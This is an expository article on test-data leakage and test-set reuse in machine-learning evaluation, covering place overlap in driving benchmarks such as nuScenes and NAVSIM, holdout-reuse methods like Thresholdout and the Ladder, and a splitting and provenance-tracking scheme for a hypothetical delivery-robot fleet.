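Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured how places that appear in both the training and test data affect test scores in *online mapping*. In this task, a model draws a map of nearby lane dividers, road edges and crossings from the car's current sensor readings. Researchers mostly use two public datasets for this task. nuScenes covers about five square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 covers 17 square kilometres of six US cities.

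The makers of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 kept each driving sequence in one set, so that the same vehicle would not appear in the same position in training and testing. This suited their main purpose, detecting and predicting traffic, because the traffic has usually changed by the next drive. But the road stays the same between drives, and in nuScenes 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2 the figures were 45% and 42%.

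Lilja and colleagues divided the data again so that each area went to only one set. This cut the overlap to about 1% in nuScenes, all of it near the borders between areas, and to zero in Argoverse 2. They then retrained existing models and scored their maps out of 100. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the real one, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. A leading model, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. The average loss across all models of this type was more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. When whole cities were kept out of training, MapTRv2 averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

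One model trained on the original split also drew a road edge that was not visible to any camera and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. Its only input was the current images, so it was probably reproducing a map of that place learned in training.

The overlap could also have misled developers about what to improve. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its validation score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 when the training and validation data came from separate places. A company that relied on the original split might have spent heavily on storing more frames of streets it had already recorded. But the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so the original scores were a better guide to which model to choose than to how well it would work in new places.

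These results leave some doubt about how much overlap matters for driving. Lilja and colleagues tested each model on the test set of its own split, so part of the drop could reflect harder streets, although they had balanced the sets for type of area, weather and time of day. Memory should also help most in online mapping, because the correct answer is the same on every visit, while a planner also has to deal with traffic that was not there last time.

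### Memorised places in NAVSIM

In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) looked for the same effect in planning. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within four metres of a training scene.

NAVSIM gives a planner the sensor readings from one moment, and the planner commits to a path for the next four seconds. The benchmark moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. It then calculates

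score = *C* × *R* × (weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort)

*C* penalises collisions that are the car's fault, and *R* is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that puts one wheel over the kerb scores zero, however good the rest of the plan is. On one narrow Pittsburgh street, moving the planned path a few decimetres to the left reduced the score from 98 out of 100 to zero. The benchmark reports the average score over all scenes.

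Poh and colleagues made a new split that assigns whole regions of four cities to training, validation or testing, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They trained four planners on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and laser ranging, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP receives only the car's motion and recent path, so it cannot recognise a place.

The three planners with sensors scored only 0.3 to 2.1 points lower when trained and tested on the new split rather than the old one, and Ego-MLP scored 2.3 points higher. These results suggest that the overlap mattered little, but the two test sets contained different scenes, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Las Vegas, for example, made up 34% of the old test set and 56% of the new one.

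They therefore compared the two versions of each planner on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. Only the version trained on the original split could have seen a scene's location during another drive.

| Planner | Score, original split | Score, separated places | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
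| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are the best evidence that the planners memorised places. A drive from the original training set had passed within five metres, in roughly the same direction, in 6,769 of the scenes but not in the other 1,172. When trained on the new set, DiffusionDrive and DrivoR lost almost nothing in those 1,172 scenes, whereas they should have done worse everywhere if the new set were simply worse for learning to drive. LTF gained in the same 1,172 scenes, but the gain disappeared when Poh and colleagues left out about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

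Differences between cities could have produced this pattern, since 739 of the 1,172 unvisited scenes are in Singapore. But the loss was also larger at visited places within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh for all three planners with sensors, although the difference for DrivoR in Boston was small enough to be due to chance. Las Vegas had only 41 unvisited scenes, too few to tell whether the same was true there.

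Most of the loss came from scenes in which the DiffusionDrive planner failed completely and scored zero, often after leaving the road. The share of such scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average score on the rest fell by only 1.4 points.

Removing the test clips from training but leaving in other clips of the same streets would have preserved most of the original DiffusionDrive's advantage. Its lead was about seven points on scenes that only the original version had trained on, and almost the same in places where it had trained only on other clips.

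DiffusionDrive and LTF learn to draw maps as a side task, and might have memorized places through it. But the gap did not close when Poh and colleagues removed the task, and DrivoR, which never had such a task, also lost points. The four planners ranked in the same order on both splits, but the differences between their scores changed. DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3 points, while DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2.

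The result for DrivoR is less certain than the others because Poh and colleagues trained it only once on each split. They trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times, and every pairing of the runs showed a loss.

### The dispute over Pittsburgh

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had reached a different conclusion three months earlier. DrivoR's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7 after they removed Pittsburgh from its training data. When they removed two simulated towns from the training data for Bench2Drive, DrivoR's driving score in those towns barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. They judged that memorised places were unlikely to be the main reason for the high scores.

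Their Pittsburgh test used NAVSIM's second version, which has a stricter score and adds the artificial views from Cao and colleagues' pseudo-simulation.

Poh and colleagues replied by repeating the Pittsburgh experiment on recorded scenes. When Pittsburgh data was left out of training, DiffusionDrive and LTF each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded scenes from NAVSIM's second version, DiffusionDrive lost 19 points in Pittsburgh and LTF lost 16.

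This reply does not fully settle the matter, because Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment without DrivoR or the artificial views. The two sides therefore used different planners and different tests. The choice of planner probably doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, since DrivoR lost 9.1 points at visited places in Pittsburgh in the main comparison. The artificial views may look too unlike the training pictures for a planner to recognise the place, but nobody has tested this. Running DrivoR on recorded scenes without Pittsburgh, and LTF on the artificial ones, would help separate the explanations.

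Chance may also have played a part. The Pittsburgh scenes in NAVSIM's second version come from only 19 drives. Poh and colleagues measured losses on the recorded Pittsburgh scenes, with 95% intervals 13 to 17 points wide. Those intervals are for other planners and exclude the artificial views, but they suggest that a rise of 3.7 points is weak evidence against memorisation.

For recorded scenes, then, the evidence that shared places inflate scores is strong. For artificial views and for closed-loop driving, it is still unclear.

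The main experiment by Löwens and colleagues supports the idea that knowing a place helps on this benchmark. They removed DrivoR's cameras and gave it stored information from earlier drives within 20 metres, which covered the road but not the current traffic. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM's first version, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. The car's initial speed often showed that the human driver had already begun to brake, and driving cautiously for four seconds avoided most trouble. On Bench2Drive, which has longer routes and more interference from other road users, the planner without cameras completed only 9.5% of routes, compared with 30.5% for DrivoR with cameras.

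### Robots that will only ever serve mapped streets

Suppose the delivery company decides that its robots will never leave the present 40 districts, and its staff map every pavement there. The robots can then reasonably rely on remembered details such as the position of a kerb, as a human courier would. Some developers build in such memory deliberately. Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini's *PriorEye* (2026) gives a driving planner stored street-level views of the route ahead. For this fleet, having the same places in the training and test data is not leakage, and a score from unfamiliar streets would understate how well the robots do their work.

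The detector's stored information must be older than the test data. If the company splits its deliveries at random, the detector may train on November clips of a street and be tested on October clips. Most of the stored information that Löwens and colleagues retrieved came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene, but a working robot has only the earlier drives. The company should therefore train on records up to a certain date and test on later ones, so that new roadworks are as unfamiliar to the robot in the test as they would be on the street.

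Memorizing a street can also cause errors when the street changes. Poh and colleagues found one scene in which planners trained on the original split failed to mark a drivable area visible to the cameras, because the benchmark's map of that place lacked it. A robot might similarly predict level pavement from its training data where workers have just dug a trench.

An overall score could hide a detector's weaker performance on kerbs altered since its training. Suppose the detector finds 99% of unchanged kerbs but only 80% of altered ones, and that 3% of the kerbs it encounters have been altered. Its overall score is 98.4% (0.97 × 99% + 0.03 × 80%), yet altered kerbs account for 38% of its misses. The company should report the score for altered kerbs separately and deliberately collect enough examples to measure it.

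A map also does not show where pedestrians are today. When researchers inserted extra road users into recorded scenes in the RealEngine simulator, the planner that drove from memory scored 28.1, while DrivoR, which used cameras, scored 53.8. A test on familiar streets therefore needs many scenes in which the robot must react to road users who were not there before.

The promise to stay within 40 districts is a business decision and may not last. A diversion can also send a robot down an unmapped street. The company could base its release decision on the score from familiar streets, as long as the decision lists the districts it covers. To open a forty-first district, the company needs a score from unfamiliar streets.

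### Which claim each split supports

| How the company divides its records | What is new in the test | What the score can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | Almost nothing | The model can fill the gaps between frames it trained on. |
| Whole deliveries at random | Traffic and pedestrians | Performance on other deliveries in the same streets and months |
| By date, with later records for testing | Later traffic and changes to the streets | Performance next month in the present streets |
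| By region | Streets | Performance in new streets of the same cities |
| By city | Streets, and local styles of kerb and sign | Performance in a new city |
| By robot | The camera, its mounting and its wear | Performance of robots that join the fleet |
| By region and date | Streets and period | Performance next month in a new district |

A good score on a harder split does not necessarily support the claims that a good score on an easier split would. If the company splits its records by region but collected them all in summer, a good score does not show how the robots would perform in winter, even on familiar streets.

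### A splitting procedure for the delivery fleet

The company wants to support one claim about next month's deliveries in its current districts and another about the first month in a new district. It can prepare for both at once.

1. *Group by event.* Staff join all clips made within 50 metres and two minutes of each other, whichever robot made them. Every still, blurred copy and synthetic version goes into the same group as its original.

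2. *Group by drive.* They add the rest of each delivery that appears in the group. In a busy district this can get out of hand, because robot A shares an event with robot B and robot B shares another with robot C, until the whole day is one group. This does no damage if the whole district goes to one set on that day anyway. Finer splits may need a limit on group size. E-Waste-Bench, for instance, does not add an altered copy to its original's group if that would take the group past 500 images. The price of a limit is some overlap between sets.

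3. *Assign whole districts.* The company gives 28 districts to training, four to validation and eight to testing, before anyone has seen a score. A purely random draw might put every hilly district in the test, so staff should first balance the sets for type of street, kerb and climate.

4. *Divide by time.* Developers train only on records made up to 31 August, and only from the 28 training districts. The testers use records from October. Those from the 28 training districts form the familiar-streets set, and those from the eight test districts form the new-streets set.

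5. *Leave a buffer.* The company uses no September records, because a skip or a broken kerb may stay in place for weeks. The gap should be about as long as the usual delay between the end of data collection and a release, since robots in the field have to cope with the same delay. Where training and test districts touch, the company also leaves out a strip wider than the cameras can usefully see.

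The strip is cheap for large areas and expensive for small ones. For a square test area with sides of length *L* and a strip of width *b* inside its border, the share lost is

1 − (1 − 2*b*/*L*)²

Excluding a 30-metre strip just inside the boundary of a square test area removes 12% of the area if the sides are one kilometre long, but 51% if they are 200 metres long. A few large test areas therefore waste less data than many small ones, but they offer less variety.

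6. *Measure the remaining overlap.* For each test set, staff calculate a separate leakage rate for every form of overlap that matters. In the new-streets set, they might find that no clips share an event or a delivery with training, that 0.4% lie within five metres of a training clip, and that 2% come from a robot that used to work in a training district. They might also find that 60% involve an operator who appears in the training data, because all the operators work from one control room. That would matter little for the kerb detector but a lot for a model that predicts when operators will take over. To look for copies that the records do not reveal, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) compares every training image with every test image by perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when a picture changes little.

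7. *Report both scores.* Poh and colleagues recommend this for NAVSIM, so that readers can separate real improvement from memory. The robots' report might give 97% for familiar streets and 91% for new ones, each next to its leakage rates and the claim it supports. (Both sets must also stay away from developers, and even then, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, repeated testing on a withheld set gradually leaks information.)

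The six-point difference would not measure memory alone, because the eight test districts might have harder kerbs. To check, the company could train a second version with the earlier records from those eight districts in place of the records from eight others. It would then test both versions on the same October clips, as in the comparison by Poh and colleagues. This requires one more training run, and the second version is for measurement only.

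Rare events are harder to test because few of them fall in the test districts. If the fleet records 22 kerbs with a hidden edge each year, the eight test districts supply about four, too few to give a useful score. For tests across cities, Lilja and colleagues recommend rotating the test locations and averaging the results. The company could do the same with its districts by training five versions of the detector, each without a different group of eight districts, and testing each version on the group it had missed. Each of the 22 clips would then be used for testing once, on a version that had not trained on its district. The average would show how well the company's training method works in new places, but not how well any one version does. Four of the five versions would train on each clip, so the developers would need access to all 22, and none could remain in the independent test set.

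## How test results influence development without training

Even when a proper split keeps test clips out of the training data, developers can still act on the test results. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics* describes a common sequence in medical research. A team sets test data aside, trains a model until it does well on the training data, and then tests it. If the result is poor, the team uses that result to refine the model and retests it on the same data. The model never trains on the test cases, but they influence its final version, and the risk of overfitting to them grows with every repetition.

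### From a test result to a changed system

Suppose the delivery company has an independent test set of 1,000 kerb clips, and its developers see each detector version's score. They might train several versions and release the one with the highest score, although part of its lead will be due to luck.

Developers might also tune a setting. Detector 4.2 scored the wet kerb's edge at 55%, so lowering the alarm threshold from 60% to 54% would turn this failure into a pass. But a threshold chosen to fit one clip may not work on another wet street.

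An engineer who watches the failed clips may notice that many show the same style of street lamp, and write a filter for its glint. A manager may notice that most failures involve deep puddles and decide that the robots need not find kerbs under more than five centimetres of water. If the testers then drop those clips, the score rises although the software is the same. (The new requirement may still be sensible, provided that the robots really do stay out of deep water.)

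Test results can also affect which data the company collects. If the detector fails on wet kerbs near street lamps in the test, the developers might film 5,000 more such kerbs. The training data then lean towards whatever this test set happened to contain. If the test set has many street lamps and few lit shop windows, the next score will overstate how well the robots cope with wet streets in general.

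All of these changes may improve the robots. The mistake is to measure the improvement on the same 1,000 clips.

### Choosing the best of 100 versions

Suppose 100 versions of the detector each find 90% of kerbs in the long run and differ only in which kerbs they miss. On 1,000 independent test cases, the standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true figure, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

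The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The best version will therefore seem to find about 92.4% of kerbs, 2.4 points more than it does. Its expected score on 1,000 new clips is still 90%. The best of ten versions would score about 1.5 points too high, and the best of 1,000 about 3.1 points too high.

This assumes that the versions' failures are unrelated, which is rarely true. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, expect successive versions to be highly correlated when they share training data and training methods. For equally good versions, the inflation is roughly

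*e* × √((1 − *ρ*) × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of test cases, *p* the true accuracy, *ρ* the correlation between any two versions' results, and *e* the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws (2.51 for 100 versions). Each version here fails on about 100 clips. If the failures are unrelated, two versions have about ten failed clips in common. If they have 91 in common, the correlation is 0.9 and the inflation drops to 0.75 points. Versions that fail on the same clips are lucky or unlucky together, so picking the best of them gains little from luck. The whole group may still score too high because the test set has easy kerbs, but that is ordinary sampling error.

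Small sets of rare events have the opposite effect. Suppose the testers have 11 clips of kerbs with a hidden edge, and each version truly finds 60% of such kerbs. The best of ten independent versions will find nine of the 11 on average, an apparent 82%. The best of 100 will find about 10.3, or 93%, and there is a 30% chance that at least one version finds them all. A manager could then believe the company had solved its hardest problem, although nothing had improved.

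### When each version depends on earlier scores

Developers usually design each version after seeing how the previous ones scored. This lets them combine changes that each scored slightly better by chance, which can mislead them much more than picking the version with the best score.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. A contestant who knows nothing about the problem repeatedly submits random yes-or-no answers to 12,000 cases, of which 4,000 determine the public score. The contestant keeps every submission that scored above 50%, then takes a majority vote among them on each case. By a normal approximation, the combined answers after 400 submissions would score about 57% on the 4,000 public cases, while the best single submission would score about 52% on average. On the other 8,000 cases, the combined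 answers are still right half the time.

An honest analyst can make a similar mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst working with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label, so no model could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst picked out numbers that correlated with the label in the training data, confirmed each correlation on the test data, and combined 500 of them into a model. The model was right more than 63% of the time on both sets. The test score was misleading because the analyst had already used the test data to choose the numbers, although confirming each correlation on separate data looks like good practice.

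### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the developers and the test data, which they call the holdout. The developers may do anything they like with the training data. To test a model, they send it to the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. It calculates the model's score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. It checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise.
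3. If they don't, it returns the training score. The developers could calculate that score themselves, so they learn only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of four points, developers whose detector scores 97% in training and 94.5% on the holdout would usually receive 97% as the result. If the detector scored 99% in training and 91% on the holdout, they might receive 91.6%, and they would have used one unit of the budget.

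Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen distance of the true score until the budget runs out. Only models with misleading training scores should use up the budget, so developers can test a great many models if few of them overfit. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. When the researchers made 20 of the numbers slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good model using Thresholdout.

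The guarantee assumes that the holdout cases are independent random draws from the conditions in which the model will work, which ten clips of one kerb are not. It also assumes that the developers learn about the cases only through the algorithm, which is no longer true once an engineer watches a failed clip. Another difficulty is that large modern models may score almost 100% on their training data and so use up a unit of budget at nearly every test. Dwork and colleagues' proof also holds with any other preliminary estimate in place of the training score, so the company could use the score on its validation data.

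### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method publishes only the best score so far:

1. The developers submit a version, and the Ladder calculates its error rate on the test data.
2. If this is lower than the best published error rate by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new figure, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise it publishes the old figure again.

Suppose the step is one point and the best score is 90%. Versions that score 90.6% and 85% both get the answer 90%, so the developers cannot tell them apart. A version that scores 91.3% gets the answer 91%. The random submissions in the attack would mostly get the same answer, so the contestant would have little to combine.

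The Ladder guarantees only that the published figure stays close to the true score of the best version so far, even if the developers design every version to fool it. It also needs independent random test cases, but the developers may see the test pictures as long as they don't see the labels. It assumes that each team submits under one name. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Five teams in one company that share their scores are similar to one contestant with five accounts.

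Both guarantees need far more test data than a delivery company has. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the scores for 100 versions are within five points of the truth. The published theorems give these sufficient numbers of cases:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fix all 100 versions before seeing any score | Every score | 1,700 |
| Ladder | The best score so far | 280,000 |
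| Thresholdout with a budget of ten | Every answer until the budget runs out | 55 million |

These are worst-case figures, and Dwork and colleagues did not intend theirs for direct use. Their simulation worked with 10,000 holdout cases and much less noise than the proof requires. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives other bounds for Thresholdout, but with a four-point threshold and 95% confidence, they cannot guarantee an error below about 18 points, however large the holdout. The methods are therefore more useful to the company as sensible habits than as guarantees.

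Blum and Hardt also give a variant of the Ladder that needs no preset step. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two versions. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. But that competition had shown little overfitting, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

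### Test reuse for medical devices

Like the delivery company, makers of medical software have small test sets and frequent updates. Alexej Gossmann, who studies the problem at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told Diagnostics World News (2019) that good medical test data are limited and may be unethical to collect, which makes it tempting to reuse them.

In *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*, Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021) modified and retrained five types of learning algorithm in successive rounds, testing each one on the same fairly small dataset every time. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises the experiment. The measured area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a healthy one, rose well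 above the true AUC. Reporting the scores through Thresholdout reduced this bias, but the added noise made them less certain. A company with a small test set may therefore have to choose between an inflated score and an imprecise one.

Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, tried to make reuse practical for small datasets by telling developers only whether each change passes. Even so, ten changes in a row allow 1,023 possible combinations of a test and the answers that came before it. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% risk of approving a bad change by 1,023. To count as more than noise, a measured improvement then has to be 2.4 times as large as in a single test, so the testers would reject many good changes.

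One method from Feng and colleagues wastes less of the permitted risk by moving an approved change's share of the 5% to later tests. A developer who expects every change to pass can put the full 5% on the first test and carry it forward after each success, but the first failure leaves nothing for later tests. Their other methods use the correlation between versions to make the correction smaller. In their experiments, these methods kept the rate of bad approvals under control and approved substantially more good changes than earlier methods.

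### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

People have reused large public test sets for years with less damage than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to replicate those of two popular image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, cite the replications as showing that both benchmarks still supported progress despite intensive use. Because both benchmarks contain only images, Roelofs and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 120 Kaggle competitions on many kinds of data.

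Kaggle divides each test set at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, while the private part stays hidden until the end and decides the winner. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public scores.

The two scores usually agreed closely. In the competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores of the best submissions typically differed by less than one percentage point. One insurance competition had 24,532 submissions, and the public scores of its top tenth were only about one point too high. A stricter statistical check found more large gaps than chance would produce, but with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a trivial gap can count as large in such a check.

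Blum and Hardt's explanation is that developers who keep a new version only when it clearly beats the old one already follow a procedure much like the Ladder. Successive versions also tend to be similar, which limits the gain from choosing between them.

### Whether this applies to small field sets

Roelofs and colleagues set aside three competitions as unusual, and all three resemble a fleet's field data. One had a public test set of only 90 cases. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. In the third, on robots recognising floor surfaces, the public and private parts of the test data were not comparable random samples. The company's 11 hidden-edge clips might contain 6,600 frames, but they show at most 11 kerbs. Next winter's kerbs are also not a random sample from the same collection.

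The feedback also differs, because Kaggle's contestants received a score but never saw the correct answers, whereas the company's engineers want to watch each failure. Suppose the detector finds seven of the 11 hidden edges, and its true rate on such kerbs is 60%. The engineers study the four failures and write fixes that cure all four, but only half of the misses at new kerbs. The true rate rises to 80%, which is a large improvement, but the detector now scores 100% on the test set. After one round of fixes, the test overstates the true rate by 20 points. Kaggle contestants also had a reason not to tune their models to the public score, because they knew that a hidden test would decide the prize. A team with no later test has less reason to avoid tuning to its test set.

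On the other side, a company may test a dozen versions a year, not thousands, and engineers who understand a failure often find a cause that also matters in other situations. However, the studies of large test sets cannot show how often engineers find such causes, because their contestants never saw the failures. The studies support reusing total scores from a large random test set, but they are weak evidence for trusting a score on 11 clips that engineers have watched.

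Reusing a test set may distort the ranking of versions less than their scores. Abrecht and colleagues cite work in which repeated testing did not necessarily lead developers to choose the wrong model, although the chosen model's measured performance could still be unreliable. The company might therefore use an old test set to choose between detectors 4.2 and 4.3, but not to tell a city council how often its robots miss a kerb.

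Old test sets also remain useful for regression testing. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes *retention* as a measure of how well an adaptive medical device's model performs on earlier datasets. Low retention may be a concern if those datasets still represent some of the device's intended patients. As with the rerun kerb clip, the company would learn more from a drop in retention than from a steady score.

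### How much to tell the developers

Testers can limit a test's influence by limiting what they report. One way to compare reports is by the maximum number of bits of information each could carry, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The table assumes 1,000 test cases, 100 in each of ten conditions such as "wet, after dark".

| What the developers receive | Maximum information | What they can do with it |
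|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Release the version or keep working |
| A total score | 10 bits | Rank versions and tune thresholds |
| A score for each condition | 67 bits | Collect more data for the weak conditions |
| A list of the failed cases | 1,000 bits | Combine versions that fail on different cases |
| The failed clips | The list and every picture | Find causes, or fit the software to these clips |

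Dwork and colleagues show that if a test of a version fixed in advance has a chance *β* of misleading the developers, then after *k* bits of feedback the chance is at most 2^*k* × *β*. With 10,000 test cases, a standard bound keeps the risk of a five-point error below 5% after 66 pass-or-fail answers or five total scores, but not after a single report by condition. With 1,000 cases, it allows only one pass-or-fail answer. The real risk is usually far lower, because developers who are not trying to cheat will use few of those bits in ways that mislead them. But the order of the rows is still a good guide to how quickly a test set becomes unreliable.

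Scores by condition can reveal more than testers intend. If only one clip shows snow at dusk beside tram tracks, developers can infer from a score of 0% for that condition which kind of kerb the system failed on. Testers could merge conditions that have fewer than, say, 30 clips each into larger groups.

The consultancy Innolitics quotes FDA guidance saying that a maker may need a "firewall" to keep algorithm developers "completely insulated" from knowledge of the test data. The documents it links to for this passage include FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which gives non-binding recommendations for software that helps detect disease in medical images.

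A complete firewall between testers and developers is hard to defend when a failure could injure someone. If a test shows a robot rolling into a cycle lane, the developers need to see why, even if the clip can then no longer be used for independent testing. The testers could first describe the fault in words, such as "misses submerged edges lit from one side", and let the developers look for similar cases in their own data. If that is not enough, the testers can hand over the clip, record the disclosure and stop counting the clip as independent.

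For larger sets, the testers can plan for this by dividing the clips at random before the first test. Suppose they have 400 clips and the detector fails on 40, with 20 failures in each half. The developers may watch the failures in the open half but receive only a total score for the closed half. After their fixes, the detector fails on two clips in the open half and 11 in the closed half. The closed half gives an estimated new failure rate of 5.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 10%, whereas the open half would have suggested 1%. The eleven hidden-edge clips are too few to divide. The testers would have to keep them all closed or hand them over and wait about six months for new ones, even if they received every hidden-edge clip that the fleet recorded.

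## Tracking influence and keeping data for independent tests

An *influence record* logs every use of a data item and of everything derived from it, so a company can tell whether anyone has used a clip since it was reserved for testing. Suppose an engineer copies a reserved clip into a debugging folder, and four months later a colleague trains a detector on everything in that folder. Neither meant to use test material, but without an influence record, the test report would still list the clip as independent.

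### A graph with four states

The log works better as a graph than as a list of training files, which would miss much of this influence because a record can reach the software through a label, a simulation or an engineer's idea. The graph's nodes are data items, labels, simulated scenes, models and decisions, and an arrow runs from each node to anything made from it or because of it. Each arrow shows the date, the type of use and the person or program responsible. A tester can find out what influenced detector 4.4 by following the arrows backwards from it.

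No published standard grades how much a test item has been exposed, so the delivery company could use its own simple scheme with four states.

| State | What has happened | What the item can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | Nobody has used the item or its result in development. | How the software handles new cases |
| Scored only | Testers ran a version on it, and developers learned only a total for many items. | Almost the same, until many totals have guided development |
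| Inspected | A developer saw the item, its label or its own result. | A failure counts in full, but a pass may come from a fix made for this case. |
| Trained on | A training run used the item to adjust a model. | Whether a known fault has returned |

Each item takes the most exposed state in its event group, so if a developer watches one robot's video of a fall, another robot's video of the same fall also counts as inspected. An item's exposure state also applies to anything derived from it, including copies, simulated scenes and models.

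The second rule needs a limit because Detector 4.4 steers the robots and so affects every clip they record. If exposure passed from the detector to those clips, no new clip could be fresh. The company should therefore use a separate type of arrow for "recorded while running this version", and exposure should not pass along those arrows.

Each state applies to only one line of software, since a competitor's robot may have been developed without the clip. The order of the states is only a rough guide to how strongly a clip influenced the robot. For example, an engineer who redesigns the brakes after watching one clip changes the robot more than a training run that includes the clip among a million others.

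The log should record which files each training run read, not which folder they came from, because a clip filed under "validation" may later be used for training. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers choose a model using validation data and then retrain it on the training and validation data together.

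### Following the wet-kerb clip

Suppose the testers release the wet-kerb clip for development, and the detector team leaves it out of the training set for detector 4.4. A search of that training set would not find the clip. But another team has trained labelling model 10 on the clip, and that model labelled 200,000 of the frames in the detector's training set. Simulation engineers have rebuilt the junction from the clip and varied the rain and the lamp to make 500 scenes, which the developers used to tune the detector. An engineer who watched the clip has also written a new requirement that robots slow to 0.8 metres per second near any kerb on wet ground.

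| Test of the new version | Its link to the clip | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The clip itself, or another robot's film of the fall | Labelling model 10 trained on the clip. | It works only as a regression test. |
| 600 simulated wet kerbs | Developers tuned the detector on 500 of them. | The score mostly describes one junction. |
| 400 reserved clips from other events, labelled by people | None | It keeps its full strength. |
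| The same 400 clips, labelled by model 10 | The detector learned from that model's labels. | Shared mistakes may raise the score. |
| A track test of the new speed limit | The clip prompted the limit. | It shows whether robots obey the limit, but not whether the limit is low enough. |

The size of the effect depends mainly on how much of the test is exposed, as in the earlier example where ten of the 20 records had been in the training data. Suppose the detector misses 20% of new simulated kerbs and 2% of the 500 it was tuned on. If the test contains those 500 and 100 new ones, the measured miss rate is 5%, a quarter of the true rate. One exposed clip among the 400 reserved ones would lower the measured rate by at most 0.05 percentage points if the true rate is 20%. One exposed clip among 11 clips of hidden edges could lower the expected rate by 3.6 points if the true rate is 40%.

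The influence that came through the labelling model is probably slight. The company could measure it only by retraining both models without the clip, so as a precaution the scheme treats the clip as trained on. The company loses only that clip as fresh evidence and keeps the other 400.

### What three provenance formats can express

Suppliers and customers would be unable to read a file format that the company invented for all this. Three existing formats each cover part of the graph.

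*PROV-DM* (2013), from W3C, the web's main standards body, comes closest. It uses entities, activities and agents to describe how things came about. An entity may be a file, a car or an idea, so the company can record the clip, the robot and the engineer's requirement all as entities. An activity, such as a training run, uses some entities and generates others, and an agent is responsible for it. One object can also be recorded as several entities. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car after the drive to Cambridge are different entities. The company could likewise record the clip before and after inspection as two entities, to show when its state changed.

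PROV has a relation for one activity informing another through something unspecified, so it can even cover a tester's remark in a corridor that leads a developer to change the brakes.

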